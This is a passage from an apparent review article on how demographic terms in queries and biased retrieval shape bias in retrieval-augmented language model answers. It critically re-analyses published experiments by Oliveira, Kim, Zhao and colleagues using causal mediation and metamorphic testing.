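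*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) contrasts two ways for a mediator to do harm. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, but in the paper's simplified account the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. Heavy radiation permanently damages the gonads, so it can cause infertility long after the exposure ends. The passage about women exaggerating pain is like the inflammation, because it does harm only while the prompt mentions a woman. A passage about the wrong illness is more like the radiation damage, because once the group term has caused the retriever to select it, it can mislead the generator even if the prompt no longer mentions the group.

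A RAG test with documents that the researcher picked measures what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. Measuring the natural direct effect requires the documents that the plain query retrieves. The two effects can differ, as in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving a treatment that works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient's aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none. If a researcher makes the patient take aspirin in both conditions, the treatment has a controlled direct effect.

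In medicine these quantities are hard to measure directly, because that would mean testing the same people both with and without the treatment. Researchers usually have to estimate the mixed conditions. Linden's method does this by giving some patients more weight than others. It assumes, among other things, that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, which randomising the treatment does not guarantee. RAG testers can instead observe all four cells, because they can save the passages from one search and paste them into any prompt.

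### Two controls

The crossover shows which component reacted to the added words, but not whether it reacted to their demographic meaning. Almost any addition moves the query vector a little and makes the prompt longer. The tester therefore needs a version with irrelevant words of about the same length and form, such as "I am at home" instead of "I am a woman".

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about a user's emails, and padded some of the questions with chatter that added no relevant facts. With BM25, the keyword method, the padding caused a drop of 28 percentage points in how often the email containing the answer was among the top five results, and a drop of 26 points in the share of correct answers. Of the questions for which BM25 had found the right email before padding, it still found it for 96% of those with the least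 padding but only 45% of those with the most. SPLADE, a retriever that learns how much weight to give each word, found the right email almost as often with padding as without.

If the padding had been a long description of the user's ethnicity, BM25's failure could have looked like ethnic bias. Repeating the whole crossover with irrelevant words, such as "I am at home", guards against this mistake. Suppose that in the invented example those words raised the rate from 10% to 13% when only the retriever saw them. Then only 3 of the retriever's 6 points would be due to the group term. A tester can also keep the length the same by comparing "I am a woman" with "I am a man", but this measures a difference between two groups and would miss any harm that both descriptions do.

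The other control is to run the same query several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. If a model gives a biased answer half the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree half the time. Counting changed answers would wrongly attribute many of these disagreements to the group term. Comparing rates of biased answers is less vulnerable to this error, because random variation makes the rates less precise without consistently raising or lowering them. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses repeated runs and deliberately corrupted search results to study how failures spread through a fixed pipeline, but it does not study demographic bias.

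Repeated runs can't make up for having too few questions. The interaction combines four measured rates, so its margin of error is wide. With the rates in the invented example and 1,000 separate questions in each cell, the margin would be about 3 points either way for the retrieval effect and 5 for the interaction. An interaction of 5 points would be barely distinguishable from zero. Using the same questions in all four cells usually narrows the margins, but a few dozen questions will rarely be enough to learn much about the interaction.

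### What recent studies have done

A search for RAG studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that applied the full crossover to demographic bias, but related work uses the underlying methods. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) explains direct and indirect effects in language models where the mediator is a value inside the network. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* similarly copies internal values between two runs of an embedder. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaces the real-world process behind each variable with the model's version, one variable at a time. Its examples include racial bias in what language models generate about substance abuse.

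Some RAG studies control the documents directly. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* adjusts how many documents from each group the generator receives, and fits a linear model that predicts the bias of the answers from that mix. With mixes predicted to give zero bias on political questions from another dataset, the answers were always less biased than with ordinary retrieval. This is good evidence that the mix of documents influences the answers, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the system's reaction to the asker's identity passes through retrieval. Measuring that would require a group term in the query.

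The email study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to separating the two stages for a trait linked to demographic groups. It used 400 questions about the inboxes of 99 people, and a program rewrote the questions with grammatical features of Indian, Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English. The program added as many dialect features as possible, so the test is a worst case. With SPLADE as the retriever, the assistant answered 92.8% of the original questions correctly. For the dialect versions, accuracy was 3.0 points lower on average, but the share of questions for which the right email was missing from the top five results was only 0.9 points higher.

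The researchers conclude that the loss arises after retrieval. This is probably true of most of the loss, since the right email usually still reached the language model. But the other four emails may have changed too, and a misleading one could have caused a wrong answer even when the right one was included. The measurements therefore don't show exactly how much of the loss each stage caused. The researchers could have measured this by giving the model the dialect question with the five emails retrieved for the original, and the original question with the five retrieved for the dialect version.

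## Does naming a group change what is retrieved, and does that explain the changed answers?

Naming a group in a query often changes which documents the retriever returns. Oliveira and colleagues published the most detailed test of how this affects answers in 2025 and extended it in 2026. Their counts clearly show that retrieval reacts to group terms, but they don't support the researchers' conclusion that most of the changed answers began in the search step. Answers changed slightly more often when the measured property of the retrieved documents stayed the same than when it changed.

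### Testing without a right answer

The study uses metamorphic testing, which suits programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether it does. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same number for 20° and 160°, and a tester can check this without knowing the sine of either. Testers call the expected relationship between the outputs a metamorphic relation.

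A fairness test checks whether the output stays the same when someone adds an irrelevant group term. *METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023) turns this into a template for testing language models. It adds a sentence telling the model which group the user belongs to, with 21 options: ten for race, five for sexual orientation, three for gender and three for age. Any output that differs from the one produced without that sentence is a violation.

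A tester can produce thousands of cases with little effort because nobody has to write down the correct answers. But a violation shows only that the output changed, and the new answer may be worse, equally good or better.

Researchers have used metamorphic testing widely. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests that vary sex, race, age and socioeconomic status in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) applies the method to RAG systems to find hallucinations rather than bias. Oliveira and colleagues used it to look for bias in both the retriever and the final answer.

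### The set-up

Oliveira and colleagues took 100 texts from METAL's sentiment test, which draws on sources such as Amazon reviews. The system had to classify each text as positive, negative or neutral. They made 21 versions of each text, one for each group term, by putting a description of the user in front of it. This produced 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts.

The corpus was 140,568 comments from Civil Comments, a former online commenting platform. Ten people rated each comment, and a comment counts as toxic (for example, aggressive or hateful) if at least half of them judged it so. About 8% of the comments in the source dataset are toxic. For each text, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular embedder, retrieved the four most similar comments.

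The text and the four comments then went to three generators: Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral AI and Nemotron-8B from Nvidia. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. All three used the same retriever, so they received the same comments for each text.

This is an odd use of RAG because a product review already contains everything needed to judge its sentiment, and four comments by other people on other subjects add little. In the encyclopedia example, by contrast, the generator looked for its answer in the passages. Retrieval could therefore matter less in this test than in ordinary question answering.

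### How often the retrieved comments changed

Oliveira and colleagues measured changes in retrieval by counting the toxic comments among the four comments retrieved for each text. They recorded a change whenever the count for the altered text was higher or lower than the count for the original. This happened in 612 of the 2,100 pairs, or 29.14%. The 2025 version reported 599, and the 2026 version does not explain the difference.

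| Category | Terms | Pairs | Pairs with a changed count | Share of all changes | Rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | 1,000 | 288 | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Sexual orientation | 5 | 500 | 178 | 29.1% | 35.6% |
| Gender | 3 | 300 | 82 | 13.4% | 27.3% |
| Age | 3 | 300 | 64 | 10.5% | 21.3% |

Race accounts for nearly half of the changes because it has nearly half of the terms. Terms for sexual orientation changed the count most often per pair. The rate was highest for "gay" (42%), "transgender" (40%) and "bisexual" (38%), and lowest for "elderly" (17%). With only 100 texts per term, these figures have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points. Oliveira and colleagues classified "transgender" under sexual orientation, and moving it to gender would change the rates for sexual orientation and gender to 34.5% and 30.5%.

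The number of toxic comments retrieved can change even if the retriever does not favour toxic comments for any group. Suppose the added words made it replace all four comments with four picked at random from a corpus in which 8% are toxic. The number of toxic comments would then differ in about 42% of pairs by chance. Replacing many of the comments, without regard to toxicity, would therefore be enough to produce a rate of 29%.

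The gap between "gay" and "elderly" is more informative because it suggests that the term's meaning had some effect. This may be because comments mentioning gay people were more often hostile on this platform. If so, much of the difference would come from the corpus rather than the embedder.

### The Retriever Robustness Score

A count of toxic comments ignores everything else about them. For this reason Oliveira and colleagues also devised the Retriever Robustness Score, which despite its name is higher when the retriever is less stable. They calculate it in four steps:

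1. Take the four comments retrieved for the original text and the four for the altered text, and scale each comment's vector to a length of 1.
2. Measure the distance between every comment in one set and every comment in the other, as √(2 − 2 × cosine). Identical comments have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones about 1.4.
3. Match the comments one to one so that the total distance is as small as possible, then average the four distances.
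4. Add the share of matched pairs in which one comment is toxic and the other is not.

Suppose three of the four comments stay the same, and a toxic comment replaces a harmless one. If the cosine between those two is 0.5, their distance is 1. The average distance is then 1/4, the share of mismatched labels is also 1/4, and the score is 0.5. Scores can in theory reach 3, but in the experiment the median was 0.97 and the highest was 2.03.

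Oliveira and colleagues call a retriever's robustness low, with a "high bias risk", when the score is above 1.31. That cutoff is the upper quartile of their own scores, so a quarter of the pairs would fall in the worst category however stable the retriever was. The 2026 version also gives 1.3089 as both the upper quartile of the full score over all pairs and the upper quartile of the distance part alone among pairs whose sentiment label stayed the same. One of the two is probably a mistake.

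A useful score should be higher for the pairs in which the final answer changed. Oliveira and colleagues tested this with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair in which the answer changed has a higher score than a randomly chosen pair in which it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

The AUC was 0.557 for Llama, 0.565 for Mistral and 0.444 for Nemotron. The score is slightly better than chance (0.5) for Llama and Mistral, and worse than chance by a similar margin for Nemotron. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates the pairs poorly and that its thresholds do not carry over from one generator to another. They still recommend it for monitoring, with separate calibration for each generator.

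### Did the answers change in the same pairs?

The sentiment label changed in 634 pairs for Llama (30.19%), 377 for Mistral (17.95%) and 693 for Nemotron (33.00%). The Llama and Nemotron rates are close to the retriever's 29.14%. Oliveira and colleagues infer from this similarity that the unfairness in the answers is "largely seeded upstream", meaning in the retriever.

But similar rates don't show that one change causes the other. In a set of 100 pairs, for example, the comments could change in pairs 1 to 30 and the answers in pairs 31 to 60. Both rates would be 30%, yet no pair would have changes in both its comments and its answers. Finding out whether changes in retrieval lead to changes in answers requires checking whether they happen in the same pairs.

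The 2026 version gives enough numbers to do this. For each generator, it reports how many answers changed in pairs with a stable toxicity count, or how many changed in pairs where the count changed as well. Subtraction gives the rest. The following table is a calculation from these published counts and shows how often the answer changed in each kind of pair:

| Generator | Toxicity count changed (612 pairs) | Toxicity count stable (1,488 pairs) |
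|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 165 (27.0%) | 469 (31.5%) |
| Mistral-7B | 135 (22.1%) | 242 (16.3%) |
| Nemotron-8B | 138 (22.5%) | 555 (37.3%) |
| All three | 438 (23.9%) | 1,266 (28.4%) |

Oliveira and colleagues report that 1,266 of the 1,704 changed answers (74.3%) came from pairs in which the toxicity count was stable. The count was stable in 70.9% of all pairs, so about 71% of the changed answers would fall in those pairs even if the two kinds of change were unrelated. The figure therefore suggests little connection between toxicity counts and answers, but it is not strong evidence that the retriever was not responsible for the changed answers.

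Among the generators, only Mistral's answers changed more often when the toxicity count changed. If the comments caused the whole difference, they account for about 35 of Mistral's 377 changed answers, or 9%. (The 612 pairs whose toxicity count changed produced 135 changed answers. At the 16.3% rate of the stable pairs, they would have produced about 100.) Nemotron's answers changed less often when the toxicity count changed, and the difference was much larger than Mistral's. A change in toxicity is unlikely to make a generator's answers more stable, so some other feature of the texts probably explains Nemotron's result.

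Oliveira and colleagues call Llama a "passthrough" for the retriever's bias, Mistral a "buffer" against it and Nemotron an "amplifier" of it, based on their overall rates. Llama's rate is 1 point above the retriever's, Mistral's is 11 points below and Nemotron's is 4 points above. The pair-level counts do not fit these names. When the toxicity count changed, the answers of Llama, the supposed passthrough, changed less often, and Mistral, the supposed buffer, was the only generator whose answers changed more often.

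The paper's statistical test, McNemar's test, cannot resolve this. It compares the number of pairs in which only the toxicity count changed with the number in which only the answer changed. For Llama these are 447 and 469, which do not differ significantly, so the two overall rates are about equal. The invented example, in which the changes never coincide, would give the same result.

The 2026 version acknowledges the problem in places. It describes Llama's numbers as a near-cancellation, not a true transfer from the retriever to the answer, and warns that testing the retriever alone would miss most of the system's fairness defects. But it concludes that defects seeded at the retrieval stage "account for the majority of system-level violations". By the paper's own measure of retrieval, at most 438 of the 1,704 changed answers (26%) could result from such defects.

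The published counts also include 795 pairs in which exactly one of the three generators changed its answer, although all three had received the same comments. In those pairs, new comments were not enough to change every generator's answer. They may still have contributed, since one generator can be more sensitive to a comment than another.

### The argument from the order of the groups

In 2025, Oliveira and colleagues found that race accounted for the most changes in both the retrieved comments and the answers, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age. They took this matching order as strong evidence that retrieval was the main cause of the changed answers.

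The number of terms in each category explains most of the match. If every term changed answers equally often, race would account for 48% of the changes (10 of 21 terms), sexual orientation for 24%, and gender and age for 14% each. Across the three generators, the observed shares were 47–50% for race, 23–27% for sexual orientation, 11–15% for gender and 8–10% for age.

Only the share for age looks too low, and this may be a clerical error. The 2025 percentages for the retriever add up to 97%, which leaves 17 of the 599 cases without a category. In the 2026 version, "elderly" also changed the toxicity count in 17 of its 100 pairs. If the 2025 analysis left "elderly" out of the age category, the expected share for age would be 2 of 21 terms, or 9.5%.

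The 2026 version drops most of this argument. It reports the rate per pair and finds no statistically significant difference between categories in how often answers changed, for any generator. The toxicity counts did differ significantly by category. Oliveira and colleagues treat this contrast as evidence that the problem lies in the embedder.

It could equally count against the idea that retrieval drives the answers. Terms for sexual orientation changed the toxicity count 14 points more often than terms for age. If such changes usually carried over to the answers, a gap of similar size should appear in the answers. But if the link were as weak as Mistral's, the expected gap between the categories would be less than one point, far too small for this experiment to detect.

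### What the toxicity count misses

None of this rules out the retriever as a cause of the changed answers. Four harmless comments can replace four other harmless comments, which leaves the toxicity count at zero but gives the generator completely different text. In the random-replacement example above, the count would stay the same in 58% of pairs even though all four comments had changed.

Oliveira and colleagues describe such a case, in which the review reads only "Didn't work". When they added the term "pansexual", the number of toxic comments remained zero, but the robustness score was 1.347, all of it due to the distance between the comments. An average distance that close to 1.4 is possible only if nearly unrelated comments replaced all four. All three generators changed their answers. The researchers classify this as bias introduced by the generator, along with 44 other pairs in which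 the toxicity count was stable and all three answers changed, but they also note that the comments had shifted. The new comments could have caused some of these changes.

The distribution of the scores suggests that many more pairs were like this. Replacing one comment can add at most about 0.6 to the score (a distance of 1.4 plus the penalty for a mismatched label, divided by four comments). Half of the pairs, or 1,050, scored 0.97 or more, so the retriever must have replaced at least two of the four comments in each of them. The toxicity count changed in only 612 pairs, so more than 400 of the pairs with a "stable" count had at least two new comments.

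The table above therefore compares pairs whose toxicity count changed with a mixture of pairs, many of which also had new comments. It can show that changes in toxicity explain few of the changed answers, but not how many answers changed because of the comments' subject, tone or wording.

The robustness score comes closer to measuring this, since any replaced comment raises it. Llama's and Mistral's answers changed slightly more often when the score was higher, based on the AUC values. For Llama, this is the opposite of the result for toxicity counts, which would make sense if its answers depended on something in the comments other than toxicity.

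Text length is another possible explanation, because adding a description of the user changes a two-word review far more than a long one. Short reviews could therefore have both high scores and many changed answers even if the generators ignored the comments. The crossover test would separate these explanations, but neither version of the study includes it.

The review "Didn't work" also shows that a changed answer may not be a worse one. After the term was added, Llama's answer changed from negative to positive, Mistral's from neutral to negative, and Nemotron's from positive to neutral. Most readers would call the review negative, so Llama's answer got worse and Mistral's got better, but the study counts both changes as fairness violations.

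Another review reads "The media could not be loaded", which looks like an error message, not an opinion. With the term "biracial" added, the number of toxic comments retrieved rose from zero to three and all three generators changed their answers. But for the original review, one generator had answered positive, one negative and one neutral. A generator with no clear basis for a label may change its answer after almost any edit.

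### The same terms with Wikipedia

In the 2026 version, Oliveira and colleagues added a test in which retrieval matters more. They took 99 open-ended questions that Hyun and colleagues collected from Reddit and searched the Wikipedia corpus described earlier for the five most similar passages. Combining the questions with 21 terms gave 2,079 pairs per generator.

They measured the overlap between the passages retrieved for the original and altered questions as Ji and colleagues did, dividing the number of shared passages by the number of distinct passages across both lists. The overlap averaged 0.33 with ordinary vector search. Two lists of five have an overlap of 0.25 if they share two passages and 0.43 if they share three, so the group terms typically replaced about half of what the generator read.

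To compare answers in free text, Oliveira and colleagues converted them into vectors and counted an answer as changed if its cosine with the original answer was below 0.85. By this measure, 51.7% of Llama's answers changed, 65.4% of Mistral's and 76.4% of Nemotron's. The table gives the results by category, again for ordinary search:

| Category | Average overlap of passages | Llama: answers changed | Mistral: answers changed | Nemotron: answers changed |
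|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.55 | 51.0% | 59.3% | 69.2% |
| Gender | 0.40 | 50.5% | 58.6% | 74.5% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.28 | 50.6% | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| Race | 0.20 | 54.2% | 72.2% | 80.8% |

For Mistral and Nemotron, the categories with the least overlap generally had the most changed answers. This is the study's best evidence that changes in retrieval carry over to the answers. Such an effect is plausible because the generators had to find their answers in the passages in this test. But the pattern rests on only four categories, and racial terms could also have a stronger direct effect on the generator. For Llama, overlap fell from 0.55 to 0.20 while the share of changed answers rose by only 3 points. The paper does not report how often answers changed when the passages stayed the same, so a pair-by-pair check like the one for the sentiment test isn't possible.

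Oliveira and colleagues argue that the order of the categories is a structural property of the embedder, since race came first in both tests. But in the sentiment test, race had the most changes while sexual orientation had the higher rate. The number of terms in each category also seems to differ between the tests. The overall averages in the Wikipedia test match the category averages only if race has six terms, sexual orientation seven, and gender and age four each. In the sentiment test, race had ten terms, sexual orientation five, and gender and age three each, although the paper describes the terms as the same.

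The similarity measure can also exaggerate changes. An answer that repeats the group term will have a different vector even if its advice is the same. When asked "What's better today than 10 years ago?", Llama first answered that it had insufficient information. When the user was described as Native American, it suggested that a Native American person would probably name their cultural heritage and traditions. Oliveira and colleagues attribute the second answer to the passages, but the generator could have produced it from the description in the prompt.

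Their other examples fit the retrieval explanation better. When asked what is a total waste of money that people still pay for, Nemotron first named Amway, a direct-selling company, and cited a passage about its recruits. When the term "Hispanic" was added, it answered with the promotion of the term "Hispán" as a move towards assimilation. The generator probably would not have produced that answer without a passage on Hispanic identity, though this system also reranked the passages. The answer is irrelevant and links an ethnic group with waste.

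In another example, Llama did not have enough information to say what everyone loves. When the user was described as non-binary, it answered that everyone loves God, according to Thomas Aquinas. The altered query had evidently retrieved an article on theology. Retrieval caused this change too, though it is hard to say whether it disadvantages anyone.

### Missing comparisons

Neither version of the study reports a control with non-demographic words, so an unknown share of the 612 changes in toxicity and of the replaced Wikipedia passages may have occurred simply because the query was longer. The differences between terms suggest that their meaning had some effect, but they cannot show how large the overall effect of naming a group was.

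The study also does not report repeated runs of the unaltered texts. Hyun and colleagues, whose texts it uses, ran both checks in their own tests of language models. They inserted random words into some texts and ran the original inputs 20 times to see how much the outputs varied.

Oliveira and colleagues instead limited randomness by fixing the starting point of the random number generator and setting the models' temperature to 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely next word far more often. This reduces the problem for borderline texts but does not remove it. Suppose that at the normal temperature of 1 a model would choose "positive" 55% of the time and "neutral" 45%. At 0.1 it would still choose "neutral" about 12% of the time, and two independent answers would disagree about 21% of the time. Fixing the starting point would prevent this only if every query used the same random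 numbers, but the researchers reset the random number generator once per batch.

Each original answer also appears in 21 pairs, so if a generator gives one original text an unusual label, that can count as up to 21 changed answers. Llama's 634 changes could come from as few as 31 of the 100 texts. The paper's margins of error, about 2 points either way, are too narrow because they assume the 2,100 pairs are independent. If all the versions of a text always changed together, the margin for a rate of 30% would be about 9 points. The true margin probably lies between 2 and 9 points, which is another reason not to read much into the small differences for Llama in the pair-level table.

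The study also lacks a baseline without retrieval, so it cannot show whether adding the retriever made the answers more or less sensitive to group terms. Oliveira and colleagues mention in the 2025 version that METAL found comparable violation rates in sentiment analysis for language models without retrieval. In METAL's question-answering test, also without retrieval, about 90% of the answers changed when the researchers named a group. METAL tested older models, and the two studies define a changed answer differently, but group terms can clearly change many answers without a retriever.

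Finally, the study used a single embedder, so its results may not be representative of embedders in general, a limitation noted in the 2026 version. The similar pattern in two corpora is weak evidence that the embedder is the cause, because both tests also used the same generators and a similar set of terms.

The generators, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Oliveira and colleagues chose them because organisations with small budgets use such models and are the least likely to test them for bias. They reasonably expect the retrieval results to hold for larger generators paired with a similar embedder. The rates of changed answers may not hold, because a stronger model might ignore four irrelevant comments when judging a review, or it might follow retrieved passages more faithfully and pass on more of the retriever's errors.

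## How do answers change when only the embedder or the documents are altered?

Unlike Oliveira and colleagues, two other teams kept the queries the same and changed only the documents that the generator read. Kim and colleagues retrained the embedder. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Tianhui Zhang, Yi Zhou and Danushka Bollegala swapped the document collection. Neither team tested whether answers depend on who is asking.

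### Retraining the embedder

Kim and colleagues wrote two sets of questions with help from GPT-4o. Each of the 145 gender test questions can be answered correctly with one name, either a man's or a woman's (for example, "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?"). The 200 political test questions offer a choice between a liberal and a conservative statement on topics such as gun control and the minimum wage.

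The bias score again runs from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women) for gender, and from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative) for politics. A text that fits both descriptions or neither counts as 0. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did most of the labelling. On a sample of political documents, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so the labels behind the political scores are not very reliable.

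The original embedder, GTE-base, is small, with 109 million parameters. For the gender task, Kim and colleagues trained it to give higher similarity scores to documents about women than to documents about men. For the political task, they trained it to score documents with conservative views higher than those with liberal views. They varied how long and how fast they trained it and how much of the network they changed, producing 60 embedders for each task. From each 60, they chose 20 that covered the whole range of bias and combined each with six generators, for a total of 240 RAG systems. Each system passed only the top document to the generator. The documents came from Wikipedia for the gender questions and from news, social media and congressional newsletters for the political questions.

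Worse search after retraining is unlikely to explain the gender results. On a standard measure of search quality, the original embedder scored 0.526, and the embedders that removed the systems' gender bias scored between 0.519 and 0.528. The political versions' scores fell further, to as low as 0.481.

The training also helps show whether the original embedder's score of −0.25 comes from the embedder or the corpus. To monitor the training, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write four documents for each gender question, two about men and two about women. On this balanced collection, the original embedder scored −0.52, which corresponds to picking a document about a man roughly three times out of four. The embedder therefore seems to favour men by itself, unless GPT-4o happened to write documents about men that fitted the questions better.

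### The linear model

For every generator, the system's bias rose in a nearly straight line as the embedder's bias rose. Kim and colleagues describe this with an equation:

R = sE + L + ε

- **R** is the bias of the whole system, meaning the average score of its answers.
- **E** is the embedder's bias, meaning the average score of the top document. It includes any bias in the corpus.
- **s** is the generator's sensitivity. If s is 1, raising E by 0.1 raises R by 0.1. If s is 0, the documents' bias has no effect on the answers.
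- **L** is the generator's bias when it answers without documents.
- **ε** is an error term for everything else, such as documents that are irrelevant or poorly written.

The published tables give enough numbers to work this out for one generator, Llama 3.1 8B, on the gender questions. With the original embedder, E is −0.25 and R is −0.62. The system reaches a score of zero when E is 0.38. A line through these two points has a slope of

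s = (0 − (−0.62)) / (0.38 − (−0.25)) = 0.62 / 0.63 = 0.98

and at E = 0 it has a height of −0.62 + 0.98 × 0.25 = −0.37. (This calculation is rougher than the researchers' own lines, which they fitted to 20 embedders.) A slope of 0.98 means that nearly all of a change in the documents' bias passes into the answers.

If the error term were zero, the line's height at E = 0 would equal L, the model's bias without documents. But L is −0.52, so the error term must be about 0.15. With 145 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to 0.14 either way, so a gap of 0.15 for one model could be chance. However, all six generators show a gap in the same direction, between 0.15 and 0.29, so the error term is probably not just random noise. The generators favour men less when they read an even mix of documents than when they answer from memory. On politics, the gap is between 0.5 and 0.8 for the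 three Llama models and Mistral. Testing a generator alone is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave with neutral documents.

### Why a neutral embedder was not enough

At E = 0, Llama 8B would still have a score of −0.37, or about 68 men for every 32 women. For the six systems to score zero on gender, the embedder had to favour women, with scores from 0.32 to 0.38. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fair system may need an embedder biased in the opposite direction to its generator.

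This is puzzling at first. If almost all of a change in the documents passes into the answers, one might expect balanced documents to produce balanced answers. One possible explanation is that many retrieved documents are not about a man or a woman at all, and so leave the generator to answer from memory. Suppose that for 100 questions an embedder returns 35 documents about men, 10 about women and 55 about neither, so E is −0.25. Suppose also that the generator names whoever the document is about, and otherwise answers from memory with Llama's bias of −0.52. Then

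R = (10 − 35 − 0.52 × 55) / 100 = −0.54

The invented system is slightly more biased than either the documents or the model alone, because the two biases affect different questions and add up. If the 45 documents about people were evenly split, the system would still score −0.29. To reach zero, documents about women would have to outnumber those about men by about 29. The system has a slope of 1 and, like the real ones, needs an embedder that favours women to reach zero. The published averages fit this explanation but do not prove it.

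How much of the bias comes from retrieval depends on what one compares it with. For Llama 8B the scores are:

| Condition | Gender | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | −0.52 | −0.85 |
| Original embedder | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| Neutral embedder (calculated) | −0.37 | −0.24 |

Compared with the model alone, retrieval with the original embedder increased gender bias by 0.10 but reduced political bias by 0.35. Replacing that embedder with a neutral one would remove 40% of the gender bias (0.25 of 0.62) and 52% of the political bias (0.26 of 0.50).

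By the same calculation, a neutral embedder would remove 40% to 44% of the gender bias for each of the six generators, so retrieval causes a large part of the gender bias on these questions, but less than half. On politics, it would remove 45% to 91% of the bias for five of the generators. The sixth, Gemma 27B, had almost no political bias to remove. All these percentages count the corpus's bias as part of the embedder's.

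### Why political bias responded less

Kim and colleagues report that all six generators were less sensitive to the documents on politics than on gender. The two-point calculation gives slopes from 0.83 to 1.12 for gender, though a slope above 1 shows how rough the calculation is. For politics, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.29 for the two Gemma models, 0.54 for Mistral and 0.60 for Llama 8B. But the two larger Llama models, 70B and 405B, have slopes of 0.93 and 1.0, close to their slopes for gender.

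The researchers suggest several reasons. Developers train models to avoid gender stereotypes about occupations and pronouns, but not to balance the famous people they name, so a document can easily influence whom they name. Gemma models tend to stay near the political centre whatever documents they are given. Larger models may follow the text in their prompt more closely, which would explain the results for the two large Llamas.

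The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to gender or politics. A biography can contain the requested name, so the generator only has to copy it. A newsletter about gun control may not match either of the two statements offered, so the generator has to infer which one the newsletter supports.

If the slope is low enough, no embedder can balance the system. The embedder's score can't exceed 1, so if a system scores −0.5 with neutral documents and its slope is 0.3, the most biased embedder possible would bring it only to −0.2. In Kim and colleagues' additional tests, this happened with Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong liberal bias and very low political sensitivity.

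The linear pattern also held with a second embedder, E5-base-v2, and with different corpora, though the slopes shifted somewhat. Picking at random from the top three or eight documents, instead of always using the first, barely changed the bias, because most of the lower-ranked documents were also about men or had liberal views.

### Changing the corpus

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the embedder fixed and changed the corpus. They built a collection of 352 documents for the gender questions, half about men and half about women, and one of 2,564 documents for the political questions, half liberal and half conservative. They then varied these proportions, using Llama 405B as the generator.

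With the original embedder, the system's bias rose linearly with the corpus's bias. Adding documents about women to a collection therefore makes the answers name more women, even if the embedder and generator stay the same. However, even when the corpus was balanced with equal numbers of documents, the system's bias reached zero only with a retrained embedder.

The linear relationship did not hold for an embedder that the researchers had trained very heavily to favour women or conservative views. Such an embedder can probably find a favoured document as long as the collection contains a few, so their proportion hardly matters.

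Small changes around an even split of the documents did not alter which embedder worked best. This result is useful for operators who update their documents, but the test covered only small changes in small collections.

### Setting the mix of documents directly

Retraining dozens of embedders is laborious, and the resulting bias is hard to control, so Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues used a reranker instead in *ReFaRAG*. They split a collection of political statements into liberal and conservative halves and retrieved the best match for each question from each half. The reranker then passed on the conservative statement with probability p and the liberal one otherwise. The documents' average score is 2p − 1, so choosing the conservative statement 70% of the time gives a score of 0.4.

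All four generators they tested, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, produced a straight line. With a single document, this follows from arithmetic. Let C be the system's score when every document is conservative and D its score when every document is liberal. If the reranker mixes the two at random, the expected score is

R = pC + (1 − p)D = (C + D)/2 + E × (C − D)/2

This is a straight line regardless of how the generator behaves. Its slope is half the difference between the two extremes, and its height at E = 0 is their average. The formula does not include L, the generator's bias without documents, which helps explain why the error term in Kim and colleagues' equation is so large. Their results did not have to fall on straight lines, because they retrained the embedder instead of mixing documents at random.

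*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* extends the same group's model to two, three and five documents, giving each position in the ranking its own weight. A simple sum might have failed here, because two documents that agree could have more influence together than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers tested the model by predicting the bias for mixes they had not used to fit it. On political questions, the model accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation between mixes. On gender questions, it accounted for about 99% with two documents, but only 40% for Gemma with five.

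Their gender results differ greatly from those of Kim and colleagues. Each question offered a man and a woman, such as Plato and the philosopher Susanne Langer, and the generator had to choose one. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B chose almost evenly, scoring −0.07. With one retrieved document, it scored −0.80, the same as the documents themselves, and with five it scored −0.66. Nearly all of the bias in this system therefore came from retrieval, whereas in Kim and colleagues' test the same model already scored −0.52 without documents. The difference is probably due to the form of the question. A model mostly produces men's names when it has to recall one, but here it only had to choose between two given names, and the prompt told it to use the document. The corpus was also heavily male, at −0.49.

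Refusals make it harder to compare a model's answers with and without documents. Zhao and colleagues report that Gemma refused to answer 85.5% of the political questions without documents but only 8% with them. They suggest that the model may take a document as a sign of the user's views, or that documents weaken its safety training.

Without documents, Gemma answered just 29 of the 200 questions, and its score of −0.145 implies that it chose the liberal statement all 29 times. The score was close to neutral only because a refusal counts as 0. With retrieval the score was slightly further from neutral, at −0.20, but it corresponds to a much more even split of about 112 liberal and 72 conservative answers.

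### Stereotyped and anti-stereotyped documents

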